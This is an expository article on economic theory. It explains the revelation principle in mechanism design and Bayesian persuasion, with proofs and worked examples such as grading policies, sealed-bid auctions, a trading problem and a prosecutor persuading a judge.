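# Bayesian persuasion and the revelation principle: when as many messages as types are enough

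## Senders, receivers, messages, and what "without loss" means

Bayesian persuasion and mechanism design are two branches of economic theory that study communication between people whose knowledge and interests differ. In Bayesian persuasion, one party decides what another will find out, hoping to influence the other's decision. Mechanism design is the study of which rules (an auction, a voting procedure, a contract) a designer should write when the outcome has to depend on facts that only the participants know. The difficulty in both fields is that people could communicate in endlessly many ways. A school can grade its students on a scale of two or of fifty, or write a page about each. An auctioneer can ask for a single bid or for answers to a long questionnaire. Finding the best arrangement would seem to require searching through all of these.

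Each field has a theorem that narrows the search. Several economists independently found the revelation principle around the end of the 1970s. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives a very broad version, which says that a trustworthy mediator can reproduce whatever rational people would do under any institution, with everyone reporting honestly to the mediator and following the mediator's recommendations. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved a close counterpart for persuasion, which says that a sender loses nothing by using messages that only recommend an action.

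A short list of messages is enough when somebody has committed in advance to a rule, the messages cost nothing to send, and their readers draw correct inferences. Reports to a designer then need only one message per possible piece of private knowledge, and advice to a decision-maker needs only one per available action. If nobody has committed, a short list still achieves a lot, though people may stop reporting truthfully and some of the guarantees get weaker. If particular messages are costly to send, the theorems can fail outright, because messages are no longer interchangeable. If readers draw mistaken inferences, the result depends on whether two messages that prompted the same action would still prompt it after the sender merged them into one. They would for some kinds of mistake, including that of the "cursed" reader, who underrates how far a message depends on what its sender knows,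 when a single sender has committed to a rule.

### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a school is trying to place a graduate with an employer. The school is the *sender* because it controls what the employer learns. The employer is the *receiver*, who sees what the school provides and then chooses an action, here whether to hire. The *state* is the fact that matters to the decision and that the receiver does not know, here whether the graduate is strong or weak. A *type* is what a player privately knows. If the school knows whether the graduate is strong or weak, its type is the state. Types can also concern other things, such as how much an item is worth to a bidder in an auction. The employer could have a type too, such as how badly it needs staff.

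A *message* is what the receiver sees, such as a grade, and the *message set* contains all available messages. A *signal* is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the word this way, while other economists call the rule an experiment or an information structure. In the older literature on job-market signalling, a signal is a single costly act, such as getting a degree.

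The receiver starts with a *prior*, a probability for each state, and holds a *posterior* after seeing a message. Bayes' rule connects the two. Write $\mu_0(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$, and $\pi(m \mid \omega)$ for the probability that the signal produces message $m$ in that state. The posterior is

$$\mu(\omega \mid m) = \frac{\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(m \mid \omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \mu_0(\omega')\,\pi(m \mid \omega')}.$$

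The numerator is the probability that the state is $\omega$ and the message is $m$. The denominator is the probability of seeing $m$ at all.

Say that 40 of every 100 graduates are strong, and that the school gives an A to all the strong ones and to a third of the weak ones, chosen at random. Everyone else gets a B. That makes 60 As, of which 40 go to strong graduates, so an employer who sees an A raises the probability of "strong" from 0.4 to

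$$\frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

A grade of B lowers it to zero. The two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior: $0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.4$. This holds for every signal, and economists call it *Bayes plausibility*. So the school can't raise the employer's opinion of some graduates without lowering it for others.

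### Who has committed to what

Suppose the employer hires a graduate only if the probability that the graduate is strong is at least two thirds, while the school wants everybody hired. Under the grading rule above, every A leads to a job, so 60 graduates in 100 find work. Revealing the truth about each graduate would place 40, and revealing nothing would place none. But when the school comes to grade a weak graduate, it would rather give an A than a B. If nothing stops it, every graduate gets an A, the grade carries no information, and the employer hires nobody. The 60 jobs therefore depend on *commitment*, which means that something holds the school to a rule it announced before it knew who was strong.

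Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where commitment is a fair approximation. A school may have a fixed grading policy, and medical researchers who want a leading journal to consider their trial must register its design before enrolling any patients. The receiver in their model makes no commitment and follows a recommendation only when doing so is the best choice given what the recommendation reveals, a condition called *obedience*. They also show that a committed sender does at least as well as in any other communication game, so the persuasion result is an upper bound on the sender's payoff even where commitment is doubtful.

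Sometimes a sender can reach the bound without commitment. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, proved that, apart from exceptional coincidences in preferences, a sender gains from commitment exactly when the best committed rule must randomize. The school's rule randomizes because it gives an A to some weak graduates and a B to others just like them. With two actions and very many states, the sender gains nothing from commitment for about a quarter of all combinations of preferences.

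When a sender has committed to nothing and its messages are free and unverifiable, its communication is called *cheap talk*. In the classic model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the sender observes a number and then chooses what to say about it. In equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour), the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the number. The school cannot convey even that much, because it wants every graduate hired whatever the truth.

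A designer who commits to a *mechanism* receives the messages. In Myerson's model, each person reports confidentially to a mediator, who has committed to a plan for turning the reports into recommended actions. People can still lie in their reports and disobey the recommendations.

| Setting | Who has committed, and to what | Who still chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The designer, to a plan that turns reports into outcomes or recommendations | The players, both in reporting and in acting |
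| Persuasion | The sender, to a signal, before learning the state | The receiver, in acting |
| Cheap talk | Nobody | The sender, in choosing a message after learning the state; the receiver, in acting |

Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, compare such settings by the constraints that remain. In cheap talk, the sender must find each message worth sending, and the receiver must find each action worth taking. Letting the sender commit removes the first constraint, and letting the receiver commit to a decision rule removes the second. Either change makes more outcomes possible, which is one reason to expect the number of messages needed to depend on who has committed.

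### Three strengths of "without loss"

Theorists say that restricting attention to a small message set is "without loss of generality", but what the restriction preserves varies by theorem.

The strongest claim is that the small set reproduces every *outcome*, meaning how often each action occurs in each state or for each combination of types. The revelation principle and Kamenica and Gentzkow's result on recommended actions are both this strong. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result preserves the receiver's behaviour in each state, but not the receiver's beliefs. If a school that used to award both A+ and A, each good enough for a job, now writes only "hire", the same people get jobs but the employer knows less about them.

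A weaker claim is that the small set reproduces every *combination of payoffs*, since different outcomes can have the same payoffs. Suppose strong graduates are either chemists or linguists, and the two kinds are equally common and equally valuable. A rule that places all the chemists and half the linguists gives the school and the employer the same average payoffs as one that places all the linguists and half the chemists, though different people get the jobs. A message set can therefore allow these payoffs without allowing both outcomes.

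The number of messages needed depends on whose payoffs must be reproduced. In *A belief-based approach to signaling*, Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2025) show that without commitment, as many messages as types can reproduce every list of payoffs to the sender's types that an equilibrium allows. Matching the receiver's average payoff as well takes one more. Heumann (2020), in *On the cardinality of the message space in sender-receiver games*, allows for several receivers and shows that the number of types plus the number of receivers is enough for every equilibrium payoff combination. One message fewer is enough for the efficient combinations, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. With ten types and one receiver, eleven messages are therefore enough for all equilibrium payoff combinations, and ten are enough for the efficient ones.

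The weakest claim concerns only the *best attainable payoff*, usually the sender's. Kamenica and Lin note that as many messages as states are enough for this in cheap talk, and that a committed sender needs only the smaller of the number of states and the number of actions. Koessler and colleagues give a theorem for a committed sender that covers every type-by-type list of payoffs. It assumes twice as many messages as types, which is enough but may be more than necessary. For a sender with ten types, facing an employer who can choose among a hundred salaries, ten messages are therefore enough for the best rule, while the theorem covering all the payoff lists assumes twenty.

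How strong a version of "without loss" is needed depends on the purpose. A school looking for its best grading policy needs only the weakest version, while a regulator who wants to know every outcome that some grading policy could produce needs the strongest.

### One per type, one per action, one per state

Three restrictions on message sets sound alike but mean different things. With one message per type, each player reports a type to the designer and nothing else. With one message per action, the person who acts hears only a recommended action. Myerson's mediator uses both restrictions, receiving types and recommending actions. In results about the best payoff, one message per state restricts only the number of messages, not their meaning. The school above has two states and two grades, but an A does not mean "strong", since a third of the As go to weak graduates. When the sender knows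 the state, the types are the states, so one message per type and one per state give the same number of messages, but the messages may still mean quite different things.

The counts can also differ widely. If there are twenty levels of ability and the employer can only hire or reject, two messages reproduce every outcome that a committed school could bring about. With two levels of ability and a hundred possible salaries, a separate recommendation for each salary takes a hundred messages, though the school can still get its best payoff with only two. In cheap talk the count by actions can be larger still, because the receiver may respond to a message by randomising. Wolitzky shows that one message per *lottery* over actions always reproduces every equilibrium. Even two actions allow infinitely many lotteries, although in many settings one message per action or per state is enough.

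A committed sender can lose something when there are fewer messages than the smaller of the two counts. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2019) give the example of a loan officer who reports to a credit committee on three kinds of borrower: weak, stable and fast-growing. The committee can reject the loan or approve one of two products. With three grades, the officer can steer promising applicants to either product. With two grades, in their example, one has to be used for rejection, so only one product can be approved. Real lists of grades are often this short. In a 1998 study they cite, the number of internal grades at the fifty largest American banks ranged from two to the low twenties.

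### Short lists and honest answers

The number of messages is a separate question from whether people use them truthfully. Truthfulness hardly comes up with a committed sender, because the sender's rule gives each message its meaning. If the published rule awards some As to weak graduates and the employer has read it, an A for a weak graduate is not a lie.

In a mechanism, allowing one report per type doesn't ensure that people report honestly. In an example from Myerson, a seller and a buyer may trade one object. It is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, all equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. A mediator asks each side which of its two possible values it has and, whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, has them trade at the price halfway between the reports. But a seller whose value is $0 does better by lying. Against an honest buyer, an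 honest report earns the seller $10 or $50 with equal chances, an average of $30. Claiming $80 loses the sale half the time and earns $90 the other half, an average of $45. Although this plan doesn't get honest reports, the revelation principle guarantees that another plan with the same two reports per side can produce the same outcome as the lying while making honesty worthwhile for both sides.

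That promise depends on the designer's commitment. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) studies a designer who deals with a single informed agent and cannot fully commit to what will follow from a report. The designer can still do as well as possible with a *direct mechanism*, which asks the agent only for a type. Telling the truth is still one of the agent's best choices, but the agent may do so only some of the time. The designer therefore still needs no more messages than types, but can no longer count on honest answers.

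## Myerson's revelation principle: reporting one's type is enough

A designer who can fully commit gets honest answers if the new rules take account of how people behaved under the old ones. The revelation principle is that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, whatever messages it uses, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium in which every player reports their true type and each combination of types leads to the same outcome as in the original.

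The players don't know one another's types, so the equilibrium is Bayesian. Each player sends the message that gives the highest expected payoff, given the player's own type, the probabilities the player assigns to the others' types, and how the others' messages depend on their types.

### Proof by simulation

Player $i$ has type $\theta_i$, the other players have types $\theta_{-i}$, and $\theta$ is the full list of types. A mechanism gives each player $i$ a set of messages $M_i$ and has a rule $g$ that turns the list of messages sent into an outcome. In equilibrium, player $i$ of type $\theta_i$ sends the message $\sigma_i(\theta_i)$.

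The designer now throws away the old messages and asks only for types. On receiving a report, the designer looks up the message which that type would have sent, and applies the old rule to the messages found in this way:

$$h(\theta) = g\big(\sigma_1(\theta_1), \dots, \sigma_n(\theta_n)\big).$$

If everyone is honest, the outcome is the old one by construction. It remains to show that honesty is an equilibrium. Suppose that the others are honest and that player $i$, whose type is $\theta_i$, considers reporting $\theta_i'$ instead. The lie would bring about exactly what the message $\sigma_i(\theta_i')$ would have brought about in the old mechanism. But the player could have sent that message then, and had no reason to. The old equilibrium condition says that, for every message $m_i$ in $M_i$,

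$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(g(\sigma_i(\theta_i), \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})), \theta) \mid \theta_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(g(m_i, \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})), \theta) \mid \theta_i\big],$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the others' types. Putting $\sigma_i(\theta_i')$ in the place of $m_i$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(h(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta) \mid \theta_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(h(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}), \theta) \mid \theta_i\big],$$

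which says that honesty is at least as good as the lie. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, prove the result in this way. If some players randomised over messages in the old equilibrium, the designer randomises for them with the same probabilities.

The old condition covers every message in $M_i$, while the new one covers only messages that some type of player $i$ sent. The direct mechanism therefore gives player $i$ no new ways to deviate, and it may remove some.

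### A first-price auction

Two bidders compete for a painting. Each knows how much they value it and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their bid.

Suppose one bidder expects the other to bid half of what the painting is worth to that rival. The rival's bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of $b$ in that range wins with probability $2b$. A bidder with value $v$ expects a profit of $2b(v-b)$, which is highest at $b = v/2$. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid this way.

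In the direct version, the auctioneer asks each bidder for their value and enters half the reported value as their bid. Against an honest rival, a bidder who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and pays $r/2$ if they win. A bidder with value $v$ therefore has an expected profit of $r(v - r/2)$, which is highest at $r = v$. For a bidder whose value is 0.8, three possible reports compare as follows.

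| Report | Bid entered | Chance of winning | Profit if the bid wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Under both sets of rules, the bidder with the higher value gets the painting and pays half that value. The higher value averages two thirds, so the seller earns a third on average either way. The bidders are no worse off for being honest, because the auctioneer now shades their bids for them.

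Honest reporting depends on the halving. If the auctioneer asked for values and charged the winner the full amount reported, the mechanism would still be direct, but an honest winner would make no profit, so both bidders would report half their values. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore warn against calling all direct mechanisms "preference revelation mechanisms".

The right correction also depends on what the bidders believe. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of value, so the auctioneer would have to take a third off each report instead of half. A different spread of values would require another formula. The designer must therefore know the probabilities that the players attach to one another's types. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these might become common knowledge if the designer published how often each type had occurred in the past.

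Some mechanisms avoid this dependence. If the winner pays the *loser's* report, honesty is a *dominant* strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the rival does. A bidder's report affects only whether the bidder wins, and an honest report wins exactly when the price is below the bidder's value. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a direct mechanism which keeps people honest under all possible beliefs must make honesty dominant. The revelation principle alone guarantees only a mechanism in which honesty is best given the beliefs behind the original equilibrium.

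### What the principle does for a designer

In the earlier trading example, an object was worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, and a mediator set the price halfway between their reports. In one equilibrium of that plan, the seller is honest and the buyer always claims $20. A buyer whose true value is $100 gains from this lie, just as the seller gained from lying earlier. A seller whose value is $0 gets $10 by being honest and nothing by claiming $80. So the object sells for $10 whenever it is worth $0 to the seller.

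In the simulated version of this equilibrium, the mediator ignores the buyer's report and arranges a sale at $10 whenever the seller reports $0. The buyer can't gain from lying because the report has no effect, and the seller has no reason to lie either. One message per type is always enough but not always necessary, since here the buyer's two messages could be reduced to one without changing the outcome.

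The main use of the principle is to find the best that any institution could do. Myerson looks at plans that treat the two sides alike. Call a seller with value $0 or a buyer with value $100 "eager", and the other types "reluctant". Two eager traders always trade, at $50. Two reluctant ones never do, since the seller then values the object more than the buyer. When exactly one trader is eager, they trade with probability $q$, and the eager one makes a profit of $y$ from the trade. A reluctant trader will take part only if $y \le 20$. An eager trader will be honest only if

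$$\tfrac12\, q\,y + \tfrac12 \times 50 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, q\,(100 - y), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \le \frac{25}{50 - y}.$$

The largest possible value of $q$ is therefore $5/6$, reached at $y = 20$. Exactly one trader is eager half of the time, so even under this plan a mutually beneficial trade fails to happen one time in twelve. An honest direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure, so no system of haggling or sealed offers could make such failures rarer as long as both sides are free to walk away.

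The revelation principle reduces a search through all conceivable procedures to a problem with two unknowns. Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) describe this step as converting a game-theoretic problem into a decision-theoretic one, since the designer only has to check whether each player would be honest if the others were, not how players would respond to one another's manoeuvres. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its account of the work for which Myerson shared that year's economics prize, notes that direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions, and that researchers translate the best one back into something more realistic.

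### From ballots to mediators

The simulation argument first appeared in the theory of voting. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) asked whether any voting system can prevent voters from gaining by misrepresenting their preferences. He derived his answer from a more general theorem about *game forms*, which are rules that turn players' strategies into an outcome. Among game forms without a random element, only trivial ones, such as those that let one person decide everything, guarantee each player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences are.

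The same composition as in the proof above links ballots to arbitrary strategies. In *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on the paper, Vlek writes it as $v(P_1,\dots,P_n) = g(\sigma_1(P_1),\dots,\sigma_n(P_n))$, where $P_i$ is voter $i$'s ranking of the candidates and $\sigma_i(P_i)$ is a dominant strategy for someone with that ranking. The function $v$ takes rankings as ballots, so it is a voting scheme, and voting honestly is a dominant strategy in it.

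Dominant strategies are rare, as Gibbard's own theorem shows, so the argument became much more useful once it covered Bayesian equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits five papers with this extension, including Myerson's *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (1977), published in a journal in 1979. Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues (1995), in *On Arbitration for the Bayesian Collective Choice Problem*, describe Myerson's arbitrator as settling a dispute between people with private information by choosing a bargaining solution that generalises one of John Nash's. The arbitrator first has to know which settlements are possible when the parties may lie, and the revelation principle identifies them.

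Soviet control theorists were working on similar questions. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) pairs the revelation principle with the "fair play principle" that V. N. Burkov formulated in Moscow in 1969. The two schools did not cite each other in their early years.

So far, the designer has controlled the outcome and the players have only made reports. Often players also take actions that the designer can't observe. A firm can ask its managers what they know about a project, but it can't see how hard they work on it. Myerson brought such hidden actions into the theory with *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982). The designer becomes the mediator from the previous section, who answers the players' reports with private recommendations.

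After hearing the reports, the mediator works out which messages the players would have sent in the old mechanism and which instructions they would have received in reply. The mediator then works out what each player would have done, which may differ from the old instructions, and recommends that action. Players have no reason to disobey, because the recommended action is the one they would have taken under their own best plan.

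### Honesty and obedience

Let $\rho(a \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends the list of actions $a$ after the reports $\theta$, and let $p(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)$ be the probability that player $i$ attaches to the others' types. *Honesty* requires that a player who intends to follow the recommendation cannot gain by misreporting. For all types $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$,

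$$\sum_{\theta_{-i},\,a} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,\rho(a\mid\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\,u_i(a,\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{\theta_{-i},\,a} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,\rho(a\mid\theta_i',\theta_{-i})\,u_i(a,\theta).$$

*Obedience* requires that a player who has reported honestly cannot gain by doing something else. For every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i},\,a_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,\rho(a_i,a_{-i}\mid\theta)\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\theta) - u_i(b_i,a_{-i},\theta)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

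Dividing the second inequality by the probability of being told $a_i$ expresses it in terms of the player's expectations after hearing the recommendation. The player compares two actions using everything the recommendation reveals about the other players.

A plan can pass both of these tests and still fail. Suppose that a firm gives paid leave to workers who report that they are ill, and tells them to rest. A healthy worker who finds resting at home duller than working won't lie in order to rest. A healthy worker who has reported honestly may also be content to do the job. But the same worker may gain by reporting an illness and spending the leave on a second job. The full condition therefore has to rule out every combination of a lie with a later act of disobedience. Let $\delta$ be any rule that says which action the player will take after each recommendation. For all $\theta_i$, $\theta_i'$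 and $\delta$,

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i},\,a} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,\rho(a\mid\theta)\,u_i(a,\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{\theta_{-i},\,a} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,\rho(a\mid\theta_i',\theta_{-i})\,u_i\big(\delta(a_i),a_{-i},\theta\big).$$

Honesty is the special case in which $\delta$ always follows the recommendation, and obedience the case in which $\theta_i' = \theta_i$.

When nobody has private information, the only remaining requirement is obedience, but a mediator can still be useful. Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* gives an example adapted from Robert Aumann. Two players each choose whether to insist or yield. If both yield, they get 4 each. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, since each player would rather insist if the other yields. Without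 communication, the only equilibrium that treats the players alike has each choosing at random, for an average payoff of 2.5. They could raise this average to 3 by tossing a coin in public to decide who insists.

A mediator can do better. Suppose the mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability (both yield, only the first player insists, or only the second insists) and tells each player only their own part. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, and gets 5 by obeying and 4 by disobeying. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or insist. Obeying then gives 4 or 1, and disobeying gives 5 or 0. Both average 2.5, so the player has no reason to disobey. Each player's overall average is 3.33, the most that any scheme treating the players alike can achieve without giving them a reason to disobey.

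This plan works only if each player's instructions are private. A player told to yield would insist if they learned that the other player would also yield. Reports must be private too. In the best trading plan above, a seller with value $0 who learned that the buyer had reported $100 would claim $80, because they would expect $66.67 from lying and $50 from telling the truth.

In 1986 Myerson extended the principle to games with several stages, in which players learn, report and act more than once. In these games a player may receive a recommendation that should never have occurred, and we must specify what the player would then believe. Myerson allowed the mediator to "tremble", that is, to make mistakes with tiny probability, so the player can attribute the unexpected recommendation to the mediator. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* examines the case of a mediator who never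 trembles. A player who receives an unexpected recommendation must then conclude that another player has deviated, and mechanisms that use only type reports and recommended actions can no longer achieve everything that richer communication can.

### The premises, and where the proof uses them

The designer has to commit because the simulation works only if she applies the old rule $g$ to the old messages, whatever else the reports reveal. Consider a shop that sells a lamp for $50. It learns from a sale only that the customer values the lamp at $50 or more. In the direct version, customers state their exact values, and the shop charges $50 to anyone who reports at least that much. A customer who truthfully reports $80 must trust the shop not to use the number later. Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, point to this problem in dealings that last several periods,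 where a designer who has learned the agent's type may react to it, so the agent may no longer want to reveal it.

The proof also assumes a single designer. It writes each player's message in the original mechanism as a function of the player's type, but a buyer facing several competing sellers may also base their message to one seller on what the others have offered. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) study competing designers who can each disclose different information about their own rules to different people, as when an auctioneer tells only some bidders the reserve price (the lowest acceptable bid). They found outcomes that no mechanism based on reports alone can sustain, however many messages it allows. They recover a revelation principle by asking each person for an "extended type", which includes whatever the other designers have privately told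 that person.

The revelation principle requires that any type be able to send any report. The proof rules out a lie because the liar could have sent the corresponding message in the old mechanism, and this fails if that message was unavailable to them. Suppose that job applicants are weak, middling or strong, that each can pass for one level above their own but no higher, and that the employer wants to hire the middling and the strong. The employer can do this by hiring only those who present themselves as strong, since middling applicants will pose as strong and weak ones can't. No mechanism with truthful reports does the same, because the employer would have to hire everyone who appears middling, and the weak would pose as middling. A designer who simulated the old equilibrium would change every "middling" report to "strong", including those from weak applicants, who could not have posed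 as strong themselves. Kephart (2017), in a Duke University thesis on mechanism design, treats such limits on misreporting as the case where the convenience of the principle is lost.

The proof also requires that sending a message does not itself affect payoffs. It equates the payoff from a lie in the new mechanism with the payoff from a message in the old one, which is valid only if payoffs depend on the outcome and not on how the players brought it about. Suppose the old message was a university degree, which is harder for some types to get than for others. If players only have to report "I am the type that would have got a degree", types that were deterred by the difficulty of getting one can make the same report.

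The last premise is that players hold correct beliefs about one another's strategies. The proof takes the old equilibrium inequality, in which each player responds to what the others actually do, and applies it to a mechanism in which the designer does those same things for them. If players hold mistaken beliefs, whether honesty still seems best depends on whether the mistakes persist when players report their types instead of acting themselves. In the auction, suppose a bidder with value 0.6 overestimates how aggressively the rival bids and therefore bids two thirds of value, 0.4, instead of half. A direct mechanism that copied this habit would turn an honest report of 0.6 into a bid of 0.4. If the bidder learned how the rival's reports become bids, a report of 0.45 would look better, because it would become a bid of 0.3 and raise expected profit from 0.16 to 0.18. If the bidder kept the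 old mistake, an honest report would still seem best.

Dasgupta and colleagues made the same point more abstractly. Their theorem assumes that players have beliefs about one another's types and infer the messages from those beliefs. If players instead have beliefs directly about the messages others will send, each new mechanism introduces new messages and therefore new beliefs, and it may be impossible to replace the old mechanism with a direct one.

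### Other equilibria

A common objection to the principle is that the direct mechanism may have bad equilibria besides the honest one. Suppose two inspectors both know whether a bridge is safe. Their employer asks each for a report and fines both heavily if the reports differ. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is both inspectors always answering "safe".

The objection is correct, and it is consistent with the theorem. The principle guarantees that an honest equilibrium with the right outcome exists, but not that it is the only equilibrium or the one people will settle on. Novikov distinguishes two aims. *Partial implementation* requires that some equilibrium give an outcome the designer wants in each case. *Full implementation* requires that the equilibria, taken together, give exactly the outcomes the designer wants. The revelation principle concerns partial implementation.

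Simulation can even introduce bad equilibria that the original mechanism lacked. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed a mechanism with three messages for each of two players, in which all dominant strategies led to outcomes the designer wanted. When they reduced it to one report per type, leaving each player two reports, honesty was still dominant. But for one combination of types, lying was also dominant, and if both players lied, the result was an outcome the designer had meant to exclude. Some other outcome would have made at least one player better off and neither worse off. The removed message had looked redundant because its sender never strictly needed it.

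They give two reasons not to worry much about this example. First, players may well tell the truth when it is as good for them as any lie. Second, the example depends on players being indifferent between some outcomes. If no player is ever indifferent, a direct mechanism in which honesty is dominant gives only outcomes the designer wants. Soviet theorists called the assumption that an indifferent person does what the designer would like the "benevolence hypothesis", and Novikov adds that in problems of setting pay, an arbitrarily small bonus can replace this assumption.

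Neither reply helps with the two inspectors, because each strictly prefers to say "safe" if the other will, and no small bonus for honesty will change that. The inspectors know each other's types, and Dasgupta and colleagues show that for such players, direct mechanisms are not enough when every equilibrium has to be good. The mechanisms that work may use messages with no obvious economic meaning. A designer who is worried about the worst equilibrium may therefore need more messages than types.

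## Bayesian persuasion: recommending an action is enough

Myerson's mediator collects reports and recommends actions. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender only provides information, and the receiver, who has made no commitment, decides how to act on it.

### The model and the prosecutor

There are finitely many states $\omega$, and both parties start from the same prior $\mu_0$, which gives every state a positive probability. The receiver sees the signal $\pi$ that the sender committed to and the message it produced, then takes the action $a$ with the highest expected payoff $u(a,\omega)$. The sender's payoff is $v(a,\omega)$. The sender can't pay the receiver, so it can influence the action only through the receiver's beliefs. If several actions tie for best, the receiver takes the one the sender prefers.

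In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge, who can convict or acquit. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction and 0 for every acquittal. The signal is an investigation. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses, and must by law report the outcome in full.

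Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. The best investigation for the prosecutor has two possible results, $g$ and $i$, with

$$\pi(g\mid\text{guilty})=1,\qquad \pi(g\mid\text{innocent})=\tfrac37,\qquad \pi(i\mid\text{innocent})=\tfrac47.$$

The result is $g$ for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees $g$ considers guilt and innocence equally likely, and convicts. A judge who sees $i$ knows that the defendant is innocent.

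| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | All convictions | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons correctly, yet convicts 60 of every 100 defendants while knowing that 70 are innocent. The investigation also doesn't help the judge, who would reach just as many correct verdicts, 70 in 100, by acquitting everyone without any evidence.

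No other investigation leads to more convictions, however many results it can have. The judge convicts after a result only if at least half of the defendants with that result are guilty. So at least half of all convicted defendants are guilty. Only 30 defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts at most 60.

Two features of this solution hold more widely. First, when the receiver takes the sender's least preferred action, the receiver is certain that it is right. If $i$ sometimes came up for guilty defendants, the prosecutor could switch those cases to $g$, which would add convictions and make $g$ more convincing. Second, when the receiver still thinks every state is possible, the receiver is indifferent between two actions, apart from coincidences in the sender's preferences. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after $g$, the prosecutor could let $g$ come up for a few more innocent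 defendants and still get convictions.

### One label per action

A real investigation could end in thousands of different reports. Call the sender's expected payoff from a signal its *value*. Kamenica and Gentzkow's Proposition 1 says that, for any number $v^*$, the following are equivalent:

- there is a signal with value $v^*$;
- there is a straightforward signal with value $v^*$, that is, one whose messages are recommended actions that the receiver follows;
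- there is a Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors that gives the sender an expected payoff of $v^*$.

To turn any signal into a straightforward one, the sender puts all the messages that lead to the same action under one label. Let $M_a$ be the set of messages after which the receiver takes action $a$. The new signal recommends $a$ in state $\omega$ with probability

$$\pi'(a\mid\omega)=\sum_{m\in M_a}\pi(m\mid\omega).$$

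If the receiver follows the recommendations, each action is as frequent in each state as it was before. It remains to show that the receiver will follow them. Write $P(m)$ for the overall probability of message $m$ and $\mu_m$ for the posterior after it. A receiver who hears "$a$" learns only that the old signal would have produced some message in $M_a$, so the new posterior is an average of the old ones:

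$$\mu'_a=\sum_{m\in M_a}\frac{P(m)}{\sum_{n\in M_a}P(n)}\;\mu_m .$$

After each of the old messages, $a$ was at least as good as any alternative $b$:

$$\sum_\omega \mu_m(\omega)\,[u(a,\omega)-u(b,\omega)]\ge 0 .$$

If we multiply each of these inequalities by the weight of its message and add them up, we get the same inequality for $\mu'_a$, so $a$ is still a best action.

The argument also holds if the receiver is indifferent between $a$ and $b$ after the merger. The receiver chose $a$ after each old message, so $a$ was never worse than $b$, and its average advantage can be zero only if it was zero after every message. The receiver was therefore indifferent each time. Since the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor, the sender liked $a$ at least as much as $b$ after each old message, and therefore does on average.

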